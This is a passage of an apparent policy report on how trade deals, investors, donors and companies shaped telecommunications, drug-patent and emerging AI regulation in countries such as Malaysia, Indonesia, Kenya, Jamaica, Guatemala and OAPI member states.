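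The footnote gives Malaysia an argument, but no neutral judge would hear it. If the US believes that Malaysia has broken a promise, it should seek consultations "when practicable" and may then act under its own law. The other agreements work in much the same way, and they also leave the US free to impose extra tariffs in response to unfair trade practices or on national security grounds. A cautious ministry therefore has to consider what USTR would object to, however a court might read the wording.

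Malaysia exempted some cloud providers from its cybersecurity law, and Khairil Yusof of the Sinar Project, a Malaysian transparency group, fears that the clause could extend that exemption to all US companies. The text doesn't require this. A US company left out of the exemption could complain of discrimination only if the exempt companies were Malaysian or from a third country, and the best-known ones are American.

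### Whether the industry list caused the clauses

CCIA denies a direct link between the agreements and delays in regulation. Asked about what governments did after the deals, its vice president for digital trade, Jonathan McHale, told Rudnitzki and colleagues that the relationship "varies significantly across jurisdictions". There is better evidence that CCIA's lists shaped the deals themselves. CCIA asked for trade agreements as a remedy, the US negotiated them, and the agreements addressed several of CCIA's complaints. In October 2025 CCIA praised the commitments from Malaysia and Indonesia.

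Some clauses are also specific. Indonesia promised not to make US platforms support local news organisations through paid licences or profit-sharing. Malaysia promised to drop a rule that made US social media and cloud companies pay 6 percent of their Malaysian revenue into a domestic fund. Somebody must have told the negotiators about these details, but it could just as easily have been an embassy as a company.

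The US government also has its own reasons to help an industry that earns so much abroad. The agreement that the US, Mexico and Canada signed in 2018 has a ban on demanding source code and an exception for investigations, both very similar to those in CCIA's 2025 request, so the clause cannot have originated with that request. The lists probably did more to determine which countries and national rules the negotiators pursued than to supply the standard wording.

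### Indonesia's missing data authority

Indonesia's data-protection law requires a person's explicit consent before a company sends their data abroad, according to Rudnitzki and colleagues. This requirement was on CCIA's list of priorities. In the trade agreement, Indonesia promised to recognise the US as giving adequate protection under Indonesian law, which settled a question that a data-protection authority would normally study first.

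Indonesia had no such authority to study it, although the president was supposed to appoint one by 2024. Wahyudi Djafar, an Indonesian policy researcher, believes that companies benefit from this absence because full enforcement would stop them from moving data to the US. The government had already missed its deadline when Trump announced his tariffs, so the trade talks can't have caused the original delay, though they may have prolonged it.

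Juwita (2026) reported in *New data rules could unlock cross-border data flows* that by September 2026 the government had issued detailed rules under the law, but enforcement was on hold until the president approved the authority. For now, the lack of an approved authority probably weakens Indonesians' protection more than the trade clause does.

### Pressure without a deal

Brazil has signed no such agreement, but Alexandre Gonzales of the Brazilian digital-rights group Rights on the Network Coalition thinks tariff pressure fell mainly on the AI bill. The bill lost momentum in 2025, though domestic politics could also explain the delay. In the same year, Brazil passed a law protecting children online, which CCIA also objected to, so even if fear of tariffs slowed the AI bill, it did not stop every digital law.

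The evidence is more direct for a Brazilian bill on streaming services. Rudnitzki and colleagues report that the US embassy, at the request of technology lobbyists, sent an economic adviser to the Senate to argue against a vote on the bill. The Senate did not vote on it. Digital Policy Alert has found that Canada, Pakistan and India cut or abolished taxes on digital services even without a deal that required it. Researchers can observe the repeal of a tax, but not a safety duty that officials never propose.

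### After the Supreme Court ruling

In February 2026, the US Supreme Court struck down the "reciprocal" tariffs that had produced these promises. Indonesia signed its agreement the same month, on 19 February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Indonesia signed Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. Yusof (2026) reports in *Why Malaysia's 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived* that a temporary 10 percent levy then applied worldwide until 24 July, when the US replaced it with Section 301 duties over forced labour. The new rate was 10 percent for Malaysia, Indonesia and Cambodia, and 12.5 percent for Thailand, Vietnam, Singapore and the Philippines.

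Digital promises do not explain that difference well. Thailand had also pledged not to discriminate against US digital services but got the higher rate. Malaysia's lower rate depends on promised forced-labour reforms, which are in a separate part of its agreement. The Star's *Malaysia among 17 economies subject to lower 10% US Section 301 tariff* (2026) counts 17 economies at the lower rate. Only ten had signed reciprocal trade agreements by August, so at least seven got the rate without one.

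The promises may matter more in the next round of tariffs. In November 2026, USTR (2026) ruled against 14 economies in a second set of Section 301 cases, about excess manufacturing capacity. It proposed additional tariffs of up to 18 percent on Malaysian goods, and was considering up to 25 percent if it found Malaysia's commitments under the agreement unsatisfactory, according to Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026). Malaysia has until early 2027 to argue its case, and only the 10 percent duty is in effect. An official drafting a Malaysian AI bill during that time has good reason to avoid provisions that USTR might dislike.

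Indonesia's position is less settled. In October, Antara News' *Indonesia eyes stronger US trade ties through reciprocal trade deal* (2026) still described the agreement as "proposed". The agreement takes effect only 90 days after both governments confirm they have completed their legal procedures.

### Cloud services, chips and Kenya's data centre

Investment can put similar pressure on a government even without a trade agreement. Africa has 18 percent of the world's people but less than 1 percent of its data-centre capacity, iAfrica reports, and most African states rely on US companies for computing power. In draft AI policies, Nigeria, Egypt and Kenya have each described this dependence as a threat.

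The best-known case is Kenya's data centre, which stalled when the government did not make the computing purchases that Microsoft and G42 wanted. Investors normally make such demands, since a data centre needs customers. Nothing in the reporting suggests that the companies asked Kenya to change its AI Bill, so the case is evidence of bargaining power but not of influence over a rule.

The purchases could have affected later regulation. If Kenya's hospitals and tax office had moved their systems to the new data centre under a ten-year contract, a regulator who then found a serious fault in Microsoft's AI services would have had to consider what else might stop working before ordering a suspension. The government would also have been paying the company it was regulating.

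Kenya still seems to have options after its refusal. The data-centre company iXAfrica is working with Oracle on what would be the country's first public cloud region. Ghana, Nigeria and Zambia also rejected US-linked agreements that would have moved citizens' health data abroad. But African governments compete for the same projects, and Developments Today points out that the more conditions a country sets, the more it risks losing investment to a neighbour. A regional position would help, but Hilda Barasa of the Tony Blair Institute says the cost of coordinating gives countries an incentive to negotiate alone.

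Malaysia promised to align with "all unilateral export controls in force by the United States", which include controls on advanced AI chips. In return, the US may take Malaysia's cooperation on security into account when it applies those controls. The text doesn't connect chip supplies to AI safety rules, but a government that needs American permission to buy chips may not want to quarrel with Washington over a testing requirement.

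### Terms from China

Chinese terms are harder to compare because fewer of them are public. Chinese loans have financed Huawei-equipped data centres in Kenya and Senegal. Such loans commonly oblige the borrower to use Chinese suppliers, a requirement closer to the purchases Microsoft and G42 wanted than to the promises in US trade deals. The contracts are often confidential, so a condition about technology rules could go unnoticed.

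The US agreements also make it riskier to turn to China. If Indonesia signs a preferential trade agreement with a country that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests", the US may end its own agreement and bring back the original tariff. Indonesia must also tell the US before it signs a digital trade agreement that jeopardizes those interests. Europe is another alternative. Indonesia's economic minister said in November that US tariffs had sped up the country's trade deal with the EU (Antara News' *US tariffs accelerate Indonesia-EU trade deal, Airlangga says* (2026)).

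### Whether the bargain is worth it

MITI, Malaysia's trade ministry, defends the agreement as a way to protect exports and jobs. The US is Malaysia's third-largest trading partner and buys its electronics, palm oil and rubber. Cutting the tariff from 24 to 19 percent would have saved $50 million in duty on every $1 billion of exports. In return, Malaysia gave up the option to write some rules that it might not have been able to enforce. A ban on demanding source code makes little difference if nobody at the regulator could analyse the code. The clause on discrimination may even help consumers, since governments sometimes use safety as an excuse to protect a local company from competition.

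The gains have turned out smaller than that. After the court struck down the original tariffs, Malaysia's advantage over Thailand was 2.5 percentage points, or $25 million per $1 billion of exports, and the digital clauses were probably not the reason for it. *RI braces for US forced labor-linked tariffs while seeking OECD gains* (Juwita, 2026) reports that Indonesia's government expected a total tariff of about 18 percent in June 2026, barely below the 19 percent in its agreement. Ministers who signed in October 2025 could not have known how the court would rule, so signing may have been reasonable then, even if it turned out to be a poor bargain.

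The drawbacks are also likely to grow. A regulator that cannot examine an AI model today may have ten engineers in 2032, when the promises could still apply. Indonesia can leave its agreement with 30 days' notice and Malaysia with 180, but either would then face whatever tariff the US chose to set.

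## Telecommunications law: model texts, trained regulators and licensed operators

Small ministries have had outside help with telecommunications law since the 1980s, when most developing countries still ran their own phone companies, usually badly. In 1981, Africa had 0.8 telephones per hundred people, compared with 83.7 in the United States. Governments then sold their phone companies, often to foreign operators. Donors, companies and UN consultants helped write the new rules and train the new regulators. Researchers have studied what happened to prices and phone lines in some detail, but have paid little attention to safety.

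### Jamaica's monopoly licences

In 1988 Jamaica issued five licences to Telecommunications of Jamaica, which the British operator Cable & Wireless controlled from 1989. *Globalisation and Regulatory Autonomy in Small Developing States* (Lodge and Stirton, 2002) describes how the licences gave the company the sole right to run the wired phone network for 25 years, with the option to extend that right for another 25. A minister had to adjust prices every year so that the company earned an after-tax return of 17.5 to 20 percent on its shareholders' equity.

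Jamaica was short of money, and the terms of a World Bank loan limited what the state could borrow to build a network. Some economists also defend licences that guarantee a return as a way for a government to convince investors that it will not change the rules after they build. The guarantee encouraged Cable & Wireless to build, since another $100 million of equity entitled it to at least $17.5 million more profit a year, but gave it little reason to cut costs. Most of the money came from foreign phone companies, which paid Cable & Wireless to connect calls to Jamaica, so Jamaicans hardly noticed the cost.

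In November 1990 the prime minister, Michael Manley, wanted a high price for the state's last 20 percent of the shares and agreed by letter to amend the Telephone Act and the licences. A 1993 bill would have extended the monopoly to all telecommunications into, out of and through Jamaica, but the government set it aside because of strong hostility. Manley's letter fits well with the criticism by Noll (1999), in *Telecommunications Reform in Developing Countries*, that some governments cared too much about the sale price and too little about the long-run benefit to consumers.

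Jamaica's new regulator, the Office of Utilities Regulation, opened in 1997 with almost no power. Its founding Act applied only to "approved organisations", and nobody had approved any. The office concluded that it could only advise the minister, and Cable & Wireless declined to pay the levy meant to fund it. Parliament did not fix this until 2000.

The monopoly weakened for other reasons. In 1997 the US communications regulator ordered American carriers to cut what they paid for connecting calls abroad, from 57.5 cents a minute to 19 cents by 2001. A reform-minded minister, Philip Paulwell, licensed five internet providers to use satellite links in 1998, and some of them carried international calls that bypassed Cable & Wireless's exchange. The company's managers in London were also losing interest in household phone calls and wanted to sell data services to businesses.

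### What it cost to end the monopoly

The government and Cable & Wireless signed an agreement on 30 September 1999 that would open the market about ten years early, according to RCR Wireless. Lodge and Stirton report that it contained "detailed drafting instructions" for what became the Telecommunications Act 2000. Drafting instructions tell the government's lawyers what the clauses they write must do. Cable & Wireless therefore helped draft the substance of the law that would regulate it, even if its staff wrote none of the sentences. This is much firmer evidence of a company shaping its own regulation than anyone has produced about Google, Meta or Microsoft in Nigeria.

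The Act protected the company in several ways:

- The market opened in three phases, and international voice calls over competitors' own networks came last, three years after the Act took effect, according to the Office of Utilities Regulation's *The Office's Position with Regard to Interconnect Charges and Services* (2000).
- The satellite firms that Paulwell had licensed could no longer bypass Cable & Wireless's international exchange.
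- Every rule the regulator made needed parliament's approval.

Cable & Wireless also tried to remove telecommunications from the regulator's remit altogether, and failed.

Lodge and Stirton mention no cash payment for giving up the monopoly. Jamaicans bore the delay in ending it and, most likely, higher prices for local calls, which profits from international calls had subsidised. The Office of Utilities Regulation's *Evaluation of C&WJ's Tariff Application 2000/2001 and Recommendations* (2000) shows that the company still based its 2000 request for higher prices on the 17.5 percent return in the old licences, asking for seven-twelfths of the increase it would need to reach that return. In exchange for the protections in the Act, Jamaica got a promise of 217,000 new lines and a market that two mobile companies paid a combined $92.5 million to enter.

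Some people in the Barbadian and Trinidadian industry told Lodge and Stirton that Jamaica had been "taken to the cleaners". But Trinidad and Tobago refused to make a similar deal with its operator, which was 49 percent owned by Cable & Wireless, and the operator still had its monopoly in late 2001. In Dominica, a rival called Marpin won a case against Cable & Wireless at the Privy Council in London, the country's highest court of appeal, but still couldn't get its connection to the phone network restored. Letting the monopolist help write the law may have been the quickest way to end the monopoly. Three countries are too few to be sure, and Lodge and Stirton were writing before Jamaica's last phase had begun.

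### What a separate regulator changed

Jamaica is also in the best-known statistical study of these reforms, *An Empirical Analysis of Competition, Privatization, and Regulation in Telecommunications Markets* (Wallsten 1999). The study uses data from 1984 to 1997 on African and Latin American countries, with Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, Uganda and Zambia among the African ones. Wallsten counts 30 countries, but his table lists 31. The journal version, *An Econometric Analysis of Telecom Competition, Privatization, and Regulation* (Wallsten 2001), reports the same broad pattern.

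Wallsten compared each country with itself over time, which removes the influence of anything about a country that stays constant, such as its geography. He also allowed for changes common to all countries in a given year, and for income, population and several other factors. In simplified form, his main equation is:

phone lines per 100 people = country effect + year effect + *a* × competitors + *b* × privatised + *c* × regulator + *d* × (competitors × regulator) + *e* × (privatised × regulator) + other factors

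"Competitors" is the number of mobile operators that the old phone company didn't own. "Privatised" is 1 once the government has sold any part of that company and 0 before. "Regulator" is 1 if the country has a telecommunications regulator outside the direct control of a ministry. The number *e* shows whether privatisation goes better in a country with such a regulator.

| Change | Associated change in phone lines per 100 people |
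|---|---|
| One more mobile competitor | +0.25 |
| Privatisation without a separate regulator | −1.45 |
| Privatisation with a separate regulator | −0.21 |

The average was 4.45 lines per hundred people, so a loss of 1.45 is about a third. Having a separate regulator was associated with a much smaller loss, but not with a gain. The contrast was bigger for payphones, where privatisation was associated with almost 220 fewer per million people without a separate regulator and almost 650 more with one. Each mobile competitor was associated with a fall of about one cent in the price of a three-minute local call, which averaged six or seven cents in 1997, although Wallsten trusted the price data least.

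He warned that none of this establishes cause. Governments may have privatised because service was already getting worse, which would make privatisation look harmful even if it helped. A government that sets up a separate regulator may be more serious about reform in other ways.

For questions of regulatory capacity, the bigger limitation is that the study records only whether a regulator existed, not whether it could do anything. Jamaica's powerless office of 1997 would meet the definition. Wallsten called for data on regulators' budgets, staff numbers, training, previous jobs and enforcement powers, which are the things a government short of specialists lacks. His results give good reason to expect a regulator to matter when a private company dominates a market, but they don't show how many engineers a country needs. It would be optimistic to assume that creating Kenya's proposed AI Commissioner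 would be enough to help.

Noll was more sceptical that small countries should have full regulators. He thought they should probably not use their few technically educated civil servants for this work, and could instead copy simple benchmarks from elsewhere or, better, share a regulator with their neighbours.

### Starlink's licences

Licensing is one of the few decisions that even a very small regulator has to make, and foreign governments sometimes press for a company to be given a licence. In May 2025 the *Washington Post* reported on State Department cables in which American diplomats encouraged countries to approve Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service. In April Lesotho, which faced a threatened 50 percent tariff, had granted Starlink a ten-year licence. According to one US memo, Lesotho hoped the licence would show goodwill in its trade talks. *ProPublica* also reported in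 May that the US ambassador to the Gambia had pressed ministers there to approve the service.

The cables did not show Washington explicitly offering lower tariffs in return for licences. Lesotho may have acted on a guess about what would please the Americans, and a ministry drafting an AI bill might do the same.

People in Lesotho could still benefit. If Wallsten's results carry over from mobile phones to satellites, another competitor should improve service and lower prices. The pressure would do more harm if it led a regulator to drop conditions it imposes on other operators, such as local ownership, taxes or cooperation with emergency services. The 2025 reports concerned whether and how fast countries licensed Starlink, and are not evidence that any country waived a safety duty.

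### Who trains the regulators

Jamaica's regulator learned much of its job from other regulators. Britain's aid department paid for an expert from Oftel, then the British telecommunications regulator, and Canada's aid agency also helped. Jamaica followed Britain in choosing a single director general instead of a commission and in adopting price caps. But it ignored the World Bank's advice to have a separate regulator for each industry, and put phones, energy and water under one office. Lodge and Stirton conclude that the donors set only very broad limits. They add that foreign consultants gave the office more credibility with Cable & Wireless, which had its own consultants.

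Companies train regulators too. The GSMA, the trade association of the world's mobile operators, offers regulators free courses on subjects such as radio spectrum, the frequencies that phones use. The United States Telecommunications Training Institute, which the US government and American companies set up in 1982, has taught thousands of officials from developing countries without charging tuition.

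For a regulator with no training budget, these courses are another form of legislative subsidy. They teach real skills, but they come from organisations with something to gain. The GSMA, for example, campaigns for governments to charge operators less for spectrum. A regulator whose only course on pricing spectrum came from the GSMA might set lower fees without being asked. That could even be the right decision, because high fees can leave operators with less to spend on rural coverage.

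No published study seems to have tested whether either programme has changed a regulator's decisions. The number of graduates measures the programmes' reach but not their influence. A researcher could compare how spectrum fees changed after officials took the GSMA's course with how they changed in countries that sent nobody. Even then, any difference might arise because the regulators that signed up were already friendlier to operators.

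### Model laws from the ITU

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN agency for telecommunications, and it admits companies as members alongside governments. ITU's *Support for the Establishment of Harmonized Policies* describes three projects that the agency ran from September 2008 to September 2013 to align the communications laws of whole regions, using money from the European Development Fund and some of its own. HIPCAR covered the Caribbean, HIPSSA sub-Saharan Africa and ICB4PAC the Pacific islands. According to the ITU, African regional organisations and regulators' associations had requested HIPSSA.

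According to the ITU, three consultants led by Sofie Maddens Toscano wrote the first HIPCAR papers on telecommunications, and participants at workshops in Trinidad and Tobago and in Suriname revised the texts and adopted them by "broad consensus". According to *HIPCAR*, the project manager's account (Bazzanella, 2013), a country that wanted to use a model text then got a local and an international expert, who helped a national team compare it with existing law and write a bill. Officials, police, magistrates, consumer groups, phone operators and internet providers could then see the draft.

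Operators were therefore close to the process. In a presentation on the project, Ludwig (2010) lists CANTO, the Caribbean operators' association, alongside the European Commission, but none of this shows that an operator wrote any of the clauses.

It is hard to count how many states adopted the texts, because ITU's completion figures measure the help delivered, not the laws passed. ITU's *HIPCAR (Caribbean) Key Performance Indicator (KPI)* (2013) rates 43 pieces of work in the Caribbean as 100 percent complete. Its African equivalent, *HIPSSA (Sub-Saharan Africa) Key Performance Indicator (KPI)* (2013), gives an overall figure of 98 percent for 15 countries. One Caribbean item rated at 100 percent was the Electronic Communications Bill of ECTEL, the shared telecommunications authority of five eastern Caribbean states. Saint Kitts and Nevis was the first member state to pass the bill, in February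 2021, more than seven years after the ITU report. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines followed in October 2022, and Digital Watch's *Electronic Communications Bill* lists no others. By then The Voice's *ECTEL's Story Must Be Known* (2022) had quoted a complaint that the bill had taken 13 years.

South-South Galaxy's *Capacity-building and ICT Policy, Regulatory and Legislative Frameworks* says that Pacific countries have implemented the project's guidelines, but doesn't name the countries. The only independent check, Jamil's *Cybercrime Model Laws* (2014), covers only the projects' cybercrime texts, which Jamil looked for in national laws and bills.

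| Project | Subjects covered | Completion of in-country help, per ITU | Where Jamil found the cybercrime text |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPCAR | 9 | 100 percent, in eight states and for the ECTEL bill | Saint Kitts and Nevis (law), Barbados (law), Jamaica (bill), Bermuda (bill), Trinidad and Tobago (draft) |
| HIPSSA | 8 | 98 percent, in 15 states | Kenya and Tanzania (bills), Uganda and Mauritius (some provisions) |
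| ICB4PAC | 7 | No comparable figure | None in Tonga, Samoa, Fiji, Kiribati or Papua New Guinea |

At least one of these matches is wrong. Mauritius passed its Act in 2003, five years before the projects began, so it can't have copied from them. The similarity probably comes from the Commonwealth's model law of 2002 or the European convention behind it, which the ITU's consultants also used. Legislators drew on the data-protection models separately when writing national statutes.

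### What evaluators thought of the texts

Jamil harshly criticised the cybercrime models. They let public authorities order internet companies to remove any content, legal or not, without a judge's approval, and made it a crime to refuse. Under the Caribbean model, a single unwanted email could count as criminal spam. That model also criminalised acting "in excess of a lawful excuse or justification", which makes no sense because nobody can exceed an excuse.

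Jamil also complained about how the texts got their authority. The consultants had written them and workshop participants had approved them, but the ITU's member states had never negotiated them. Because the texts carried the logos of the ITU and the EU, governments took them for agreed international practice, and a ministry without a cybercrime specialist had no easy way to find out that they weren't.

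Jamil was not neutral, since he wrote the paper for the Council of Europe, whose cybercrime convention competes with these model texts, and he based his scoring partly on that convention. He also faults the model texts for lacking the legal protections that internet companies have in the US and the EU, a criticism the companies would share. Readers can still check the clause about exceeding an excuse for themselves.

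The ITU's *Global ICT Regulatory Outlook 2017* (2017) is much more favourable, crediting the projects with an "overwhelmingly positive impact", but the ITU was assessing its own work. Bazzanella was franker about the difficulties, which included elections, a shortage of local skills and requests for help that arrived only near the end.

If Jamil is right about their content, the cybercrime models gave internet companies heavier duties than the companies would have chosen. That would count against the idea that outside drafting always favours industry, and would show that a text can be bad for a small country even when no company has captured it. Consultants on a five-year project need to finish a text for many countries, and they will have left by the time a court has to interpret it.

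The Caribbean is now taking a similar route with AI. The Caribbean Telecommunications Union, which chaired HIPCAR's steering committee, has convened an AI task force to speed up a common regional approach. The task force has more than 35 members from governments, international institutions, universities, civil society and the private sector, according to the Caribbean Telecommunications Union (2025).

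### Facial-recognition standards

The ITU also publishes technical standards, which companies can propose directly. In December 2019 the *Financial Times* reported on leaked documents in which Chinese companies, including ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom, proposed ITU standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. Some of the drafts went beyond technical matters such as file formats and described uses for the technology, including police checks on people in public places and attendance monitoring at work.

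ITU standards are voluntary, but the newspaper reported that developing countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia commonly adopt them as policy. A ministry buying cameras needs a specification, and a UN standard is free and looks impartial. If the standard closely describes one company's product, that company has an advantage in the tender. If the standard requires a camera system to store a person's skin colour, as one draft reportedly did, the purchase may also decide a privacy question that parliament never discussed.

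The companies clearly supplied wording to the standards body, but whether that wording influenced any national rule is less certain. To show that it did, someone would have to find a proposed sentence in the approved standard and then a law or tender that relies on it.

### Service quality and safety

Nearly all the evidence from telecommunications concerns prices, phone lines and the arrival of competitors. Of Wallsten's five measures, the one for payphones comes closest to capturing safety, because someone without a phone at home could use a payphone to call an ambulance. But it measures access to a phone, not whether the call gets through.

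The best evidence on a duty that resembles a safety requirement comes from the eastern Caribbean. In 2007, ECTEL wrote model rules requiring operators to measure and report their service quality, and four of its five members had put them into national law by 2009. ECTEL found in 2015 that the regulators had received no measurements and enforced nothing, according to Digital Regulation Platform's *The ECTEL experience of quality of service regulation* (2020). An operator that failed to report, or lied, risked a fine of about $1,850 or six months in prison, but the regulators do not seem to have used either penalty.

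In the same consultation, ECTEL proposed stricter targets. Cable & Wireless objected that nobody had shown a need for quality rules. According to the Digital Regulation Platform, the company was right that evidence was lacking, but the missing measurements would have provided it, and Cable & Wireless was one of the companies that had not submitted them. It could apparently have met even the stricter targets, so the existing duty would have been a small burden.

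The text in this case was adequate, but operators could ignore it because no regulator asked for the figures, so no company had to weaken the wording. The newer Electronic Communications Bill also sets performance targets for every provider, according to SKNIS, the Saint Kitts and Nevis government's information service. Its effect will depend on whether someone collects the figures.

These studies contain no evidence on emergency calls or limits on radiation from phone masts. HIPCAR's telecommunications models dealt with licensing, interconnection and universal service. The African and Pacific projects also covered numbering, which includes deciding what number people dial in an emergency, but neither the ITU, in its scorecards, nor Jamil examined whether those calls connect. A country with cheap calls and three competing operators would look like a success in all of this research even if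 nobody answered its emergency line.

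## Drug patent and counterfeit laws written with outside help

Patent and counterfeit laws influence which medicines patients can get, so outside help in writing them can affect health more directly than help with phone licences. Since the 1990s, poor countries have written many such laws with free advice and training from foreign patent offices and UN bodies, and sometimes with help from drug companies. The cases of francophone Africa, Guatemala and Kenya are fairly well documented.

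### What TRIPS requires, and by when

TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, took effect in 1995 and sets minimum standards for members' patent and copyright laws. A drug patent runs for 20 years, during which its owner can stop other companies from selling cheaper copies, known as generics.

Even when a drug is patented, governments can issue a compulsory licence, which lets another company make or import the drug without the patent owner's permission. They can also allow parallel imports, in which a buyer gets the drug from a country where it costs less.

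The agreement gave the least developed countries, a UN category for the poorest states, ten extra years to comply because of their "economic, financial and administrative constraints". The WTO has since extended that period three times. The general deadline is now 1 July 2034, and the deadline for drug patents and drug-test data is 1 January 2033 (Lowé Gnintedem, 2024, *Implementing the Doha Declaration in OAPI Legislation*). A country that leaves the category sooner loses the extra time for medicines.

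A TRIPS-plus clause protects intellectual property more strongly than TRIPS requires. No WTO rule obliges a country to adopt one, so its presence in a very poor country's law needs another explanation.

### The 1999 Bangui revision

The African Intellectual Property Organization (OAPI, from its French initials) is the joint patent office of a group of mostly French-speaking states. Its founding treaty, the Bangui Agreement, applies as national law in each of them. Fifteen states signed a revised version in February 1999, and it took effect three years later. By then OAPI had 16 members, 12 of them least developed countries.

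Deere's *La mise en application de l'Accord sur les ADPIC en Afrique francophone* (2009), the French version of a chapter from her book *The Implementation Game* (2008), identifies several clauses that went beyond TRIPS.

| Subject | What TRIPS allowed | What the 1999 text required |
|---|---|---|
| Drug patents in the least developed members | Wait until 2006, later extended to 2016 and 2033 | Protection from 2002 |
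| Compulsory licences | Governments choose the grounds | Limited grounds, and a court case before another company gets a licence |
| Parallel imports | From any country, if the government wishes | Only from other OAPI members |
| Copyright | Author's life plus 50 years | Author's life plus 70 years |
| New plant varieties | Any effective system of protection | The 1991 rules of UPOV, the international plant-variety union |

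The limit on parallel imports could make medicines more expensive. In 2002 a tablet of Combivir, an HIV medicine, cost $1.96 in Togo, $0.94 in Senegal and $0.65 in India. Togo could import it from Senegal but not from India, so the cheapest legal source cost 45 percent more than the Indian one. These prices are for one drug in one year, and Deere mentions reports that some governments in the region imported medicines in breach of the agreement.

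Deere lists medicines among the products the revision newly opened to patents, while Lowé Gnintedem says that OAPI had protected them for decades. Either way, the revision set patent terms at 20 years, replacing ten-year terms with conditional extensions.

### Who drafted it, and why members agreed

OAPI's secretariat chose Denis Ekani, its first director-general, to write the new text, and hired him before the deadline for other candidates. He worked on drafts in 1996 and 1997 with contributions from UPOV, the French patent office INPI and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency. INPI also hired a consultant to help with the legal drafting. This is good evidence that INPI co-drafted the text and that WIPO and UPOV at least commented on it.

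These advisers had interests of their own. France had companies to protect in its former colonies. UPOV stood to gain 16 members at once. At the time, only 11 countries had ratified its 1991 rules, and none of them was a developing country. WIPO and OAPI get most of their income from fees paid by patent and trademark owners, and foreign companies file 85 to 90 percent of OAPI's applications. Drug companies therefore had little need to send OAPI a draft. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) alleged in 2000 that the drug industry had put pressure on the process. Deere thinks such pressure alone cannot explain the result, and she names no drug company in her account of the drafting.

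Her own explanation has five parts. French rule had left the region dependent on outside legal advice. Governments then left the subject to small patent offices that had little contact with other ministries. Those offices were too weak to supervise OAPI's secretariat, which had more money and expertise than its members. Donors used training and funding to encourage quick and strict compliance. And political leaders believed that strong patent protection would help them get aid, trade and investment.

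Mauritania's patent office had three employees. No patent official in the region earned as much as $3,000 a year, and WIPO paid for officials to attend its annual assembly in Geneva, where two weeks of expenses came to roughly a year's salary. An official who opposed WIPO's advice might have feared losing that invitation. The secretariat sent drafts to governments, but Deere found no written comments from any of them. In 2006, the heads of three national patent offices did not know that their countries had until 2013 to comply with TRIPS.

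Health officials had more reason to object but little control. In April 2001, MSF brought together 13 ministers and 30 officials from health and trade ministries, and the meeting ended with a call for changes to the agreement. But the patent offices mostly belonged to trade and industry ministries, and ratification continued.

Copyright is a useful comparison because OAPI left its administration to national governments. WIPO supplied draft copyright laws to Congo, Guinea and Mali, but by the end of 2007 only three OAPI members had brought their copyright laws into line with the revised agreement, and Congo, Guinea and Mali were not among them. The drafts apparently achieved little without a regional body that could get them adopted in every member state. If AI rules work the same way, a text that binds a whole region deserves more scrutiny than a model law that each parliament can ignore.

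OAPI has since corrected part of the problem with a further revision, signed in 2015 and in force since 2020, that lets its least developed members leave drug patents unenforced until 2033. But the 1999 rules on patents still applied in January 2024, and Lowé Gnintedem found no sign that any member had ever tried to block a drug patent. Rwanda, which is outside OAPI, excluded medicines from patents in 2009, so a least developed country could use the extra time if it wanted to.

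### Guatemala's data-exclusivity rules

A company that wants to sell a new drug must run clinical trials to show that the drug is safe and effective. A generic company usually relies on those results instead of repeating the trials. Data exclusivity stops it from using the results for a fixed number of years, even if the drug has no patent. TRIPS requires governments to protect trial data only against "unfair commercial use", and *CETA and pharmaceuticals* explains that this does not oblige them to grant exclusive rights.

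Guatemala introduced 15 years of exclusivity in 2000, abolished it in 2002, introduced five years in 2003, abolished that in 2004 and restored it in 2005. After the 2002 repeal, the United States put Guatemala on a watch list of countries whose intellectual-property protection it considered weak. According to Shaffer and Brenner (2010), in *Comments Concerning Special 301 Review*, it also warned that Congress would not approve the Central America Free Trade Agreement (CAFTA) unless Guatemala's rules matched the agreement. The drug industry had 20 representatives on US trade advisory committees in 2005. They had access to the negotiators, but this does not show that they wrote the clause.

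In *A Trade Agreement's Impact On Access To Generic Drugs*, Shaffer and Brenner (2009) studied CAFTA's effects after it took force in 2006. They looked at 77 drugs with data protection and compared some of their government contract prices with those of cheaper alternatives. Sanofi-Aventis's insulin Lantus cost $50.31, while the same amount of an insulin they considered equivalent cost $5.95. The HIV medicine Kaletra cost $472.09 a bottle, compared with $284.89 through the Pan American Health Organization. Shaffer and Brenner describe these prices as 846 and 166 percent higher, but the correct figures are about 746 and 66 percent. They also found that two Guatemalan companies had lost permission to sell generic versions of the heart drug Plavix.

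The lost permissions are better evidence of harm than the prices. The cheaper insulin was already on sale in Guatemala, so its price does not show what Lantus would have cost without exclusivity. CAFTA is also unlikely to have caused the two price gaps. Kaletra had 15 years of protection, which only the 2000 law offered. Lantus was protected until 2016, longer than a five-year rule would allow, so its protection probably came from the same law. CAFTA's main effect may have been to stop Guatemala from abolishing exclusivity again.

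Government contracts cover only part of the drug market because private buyers make 64 percent of purchases, according to *Perceptions and utilization of generic medicines in Guatemala*. A follow-up project, *Cafta And Intellectual Property In Guatemala (2010)*, used a survey and market analysis and found that people thought the rules had done more harm than the evidence showed.

Results elsewhere are mixed. *Trade agreements and drug access* cites research that found little effect in Colombia, but delayed generics and higher spending in Jordan. Palmedo (2021), in *Evaluating the Impact of Data Exclusivity on the Price per Kilogram*, suggests that studies often find small effects partly because the rules apply only to new drugs, so prices respond gradually. A study done three years after a trade agreement could easily miss most of its cost.

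### Kenya's Anti-Counterfeit Act

Kenya's Anti-Counterfeit Act of 2008 was meant to protect people from fake goods, including medicines. Its definition of counterfeiting began with acts done without permission from the owner of an intellectual-property right "subsisting in Kenya or elsewhere", according to UNCTAD's *Patricia Asero Ochieng, Maurine Atieno and Joseph Munyi v The Republic* (2020). Officials might therefore seize a good-quality HIV drug that had no patent in Kenya because someone held a patent on it in another country, such as Switzerland. Afro-IP's *Kenya anti counterfeiting act* (2009) reported that generics made up 90 percent of the medicines used in Kenya.

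Drug companies were closely involved in drafting Kenya's anti-counterfeit law. In *Pharmaceutical Companies Pushing Anti-Counterfeit Law* (Mbatiah, 2010), John Musunga, managing director of GlaxoSmithKline in Kenya, confirmed that his company and other multinationals had pushed the bill at every stage of drafting by providing "key expertise". An official of the Kenya Association of Manufacturers said that drug companies had set up its anti-counterfeit committee in 2008 and prepared a position paper for parliament. AstraZeneca, Roche, Novartis and Sanofi-Aventis also took part.

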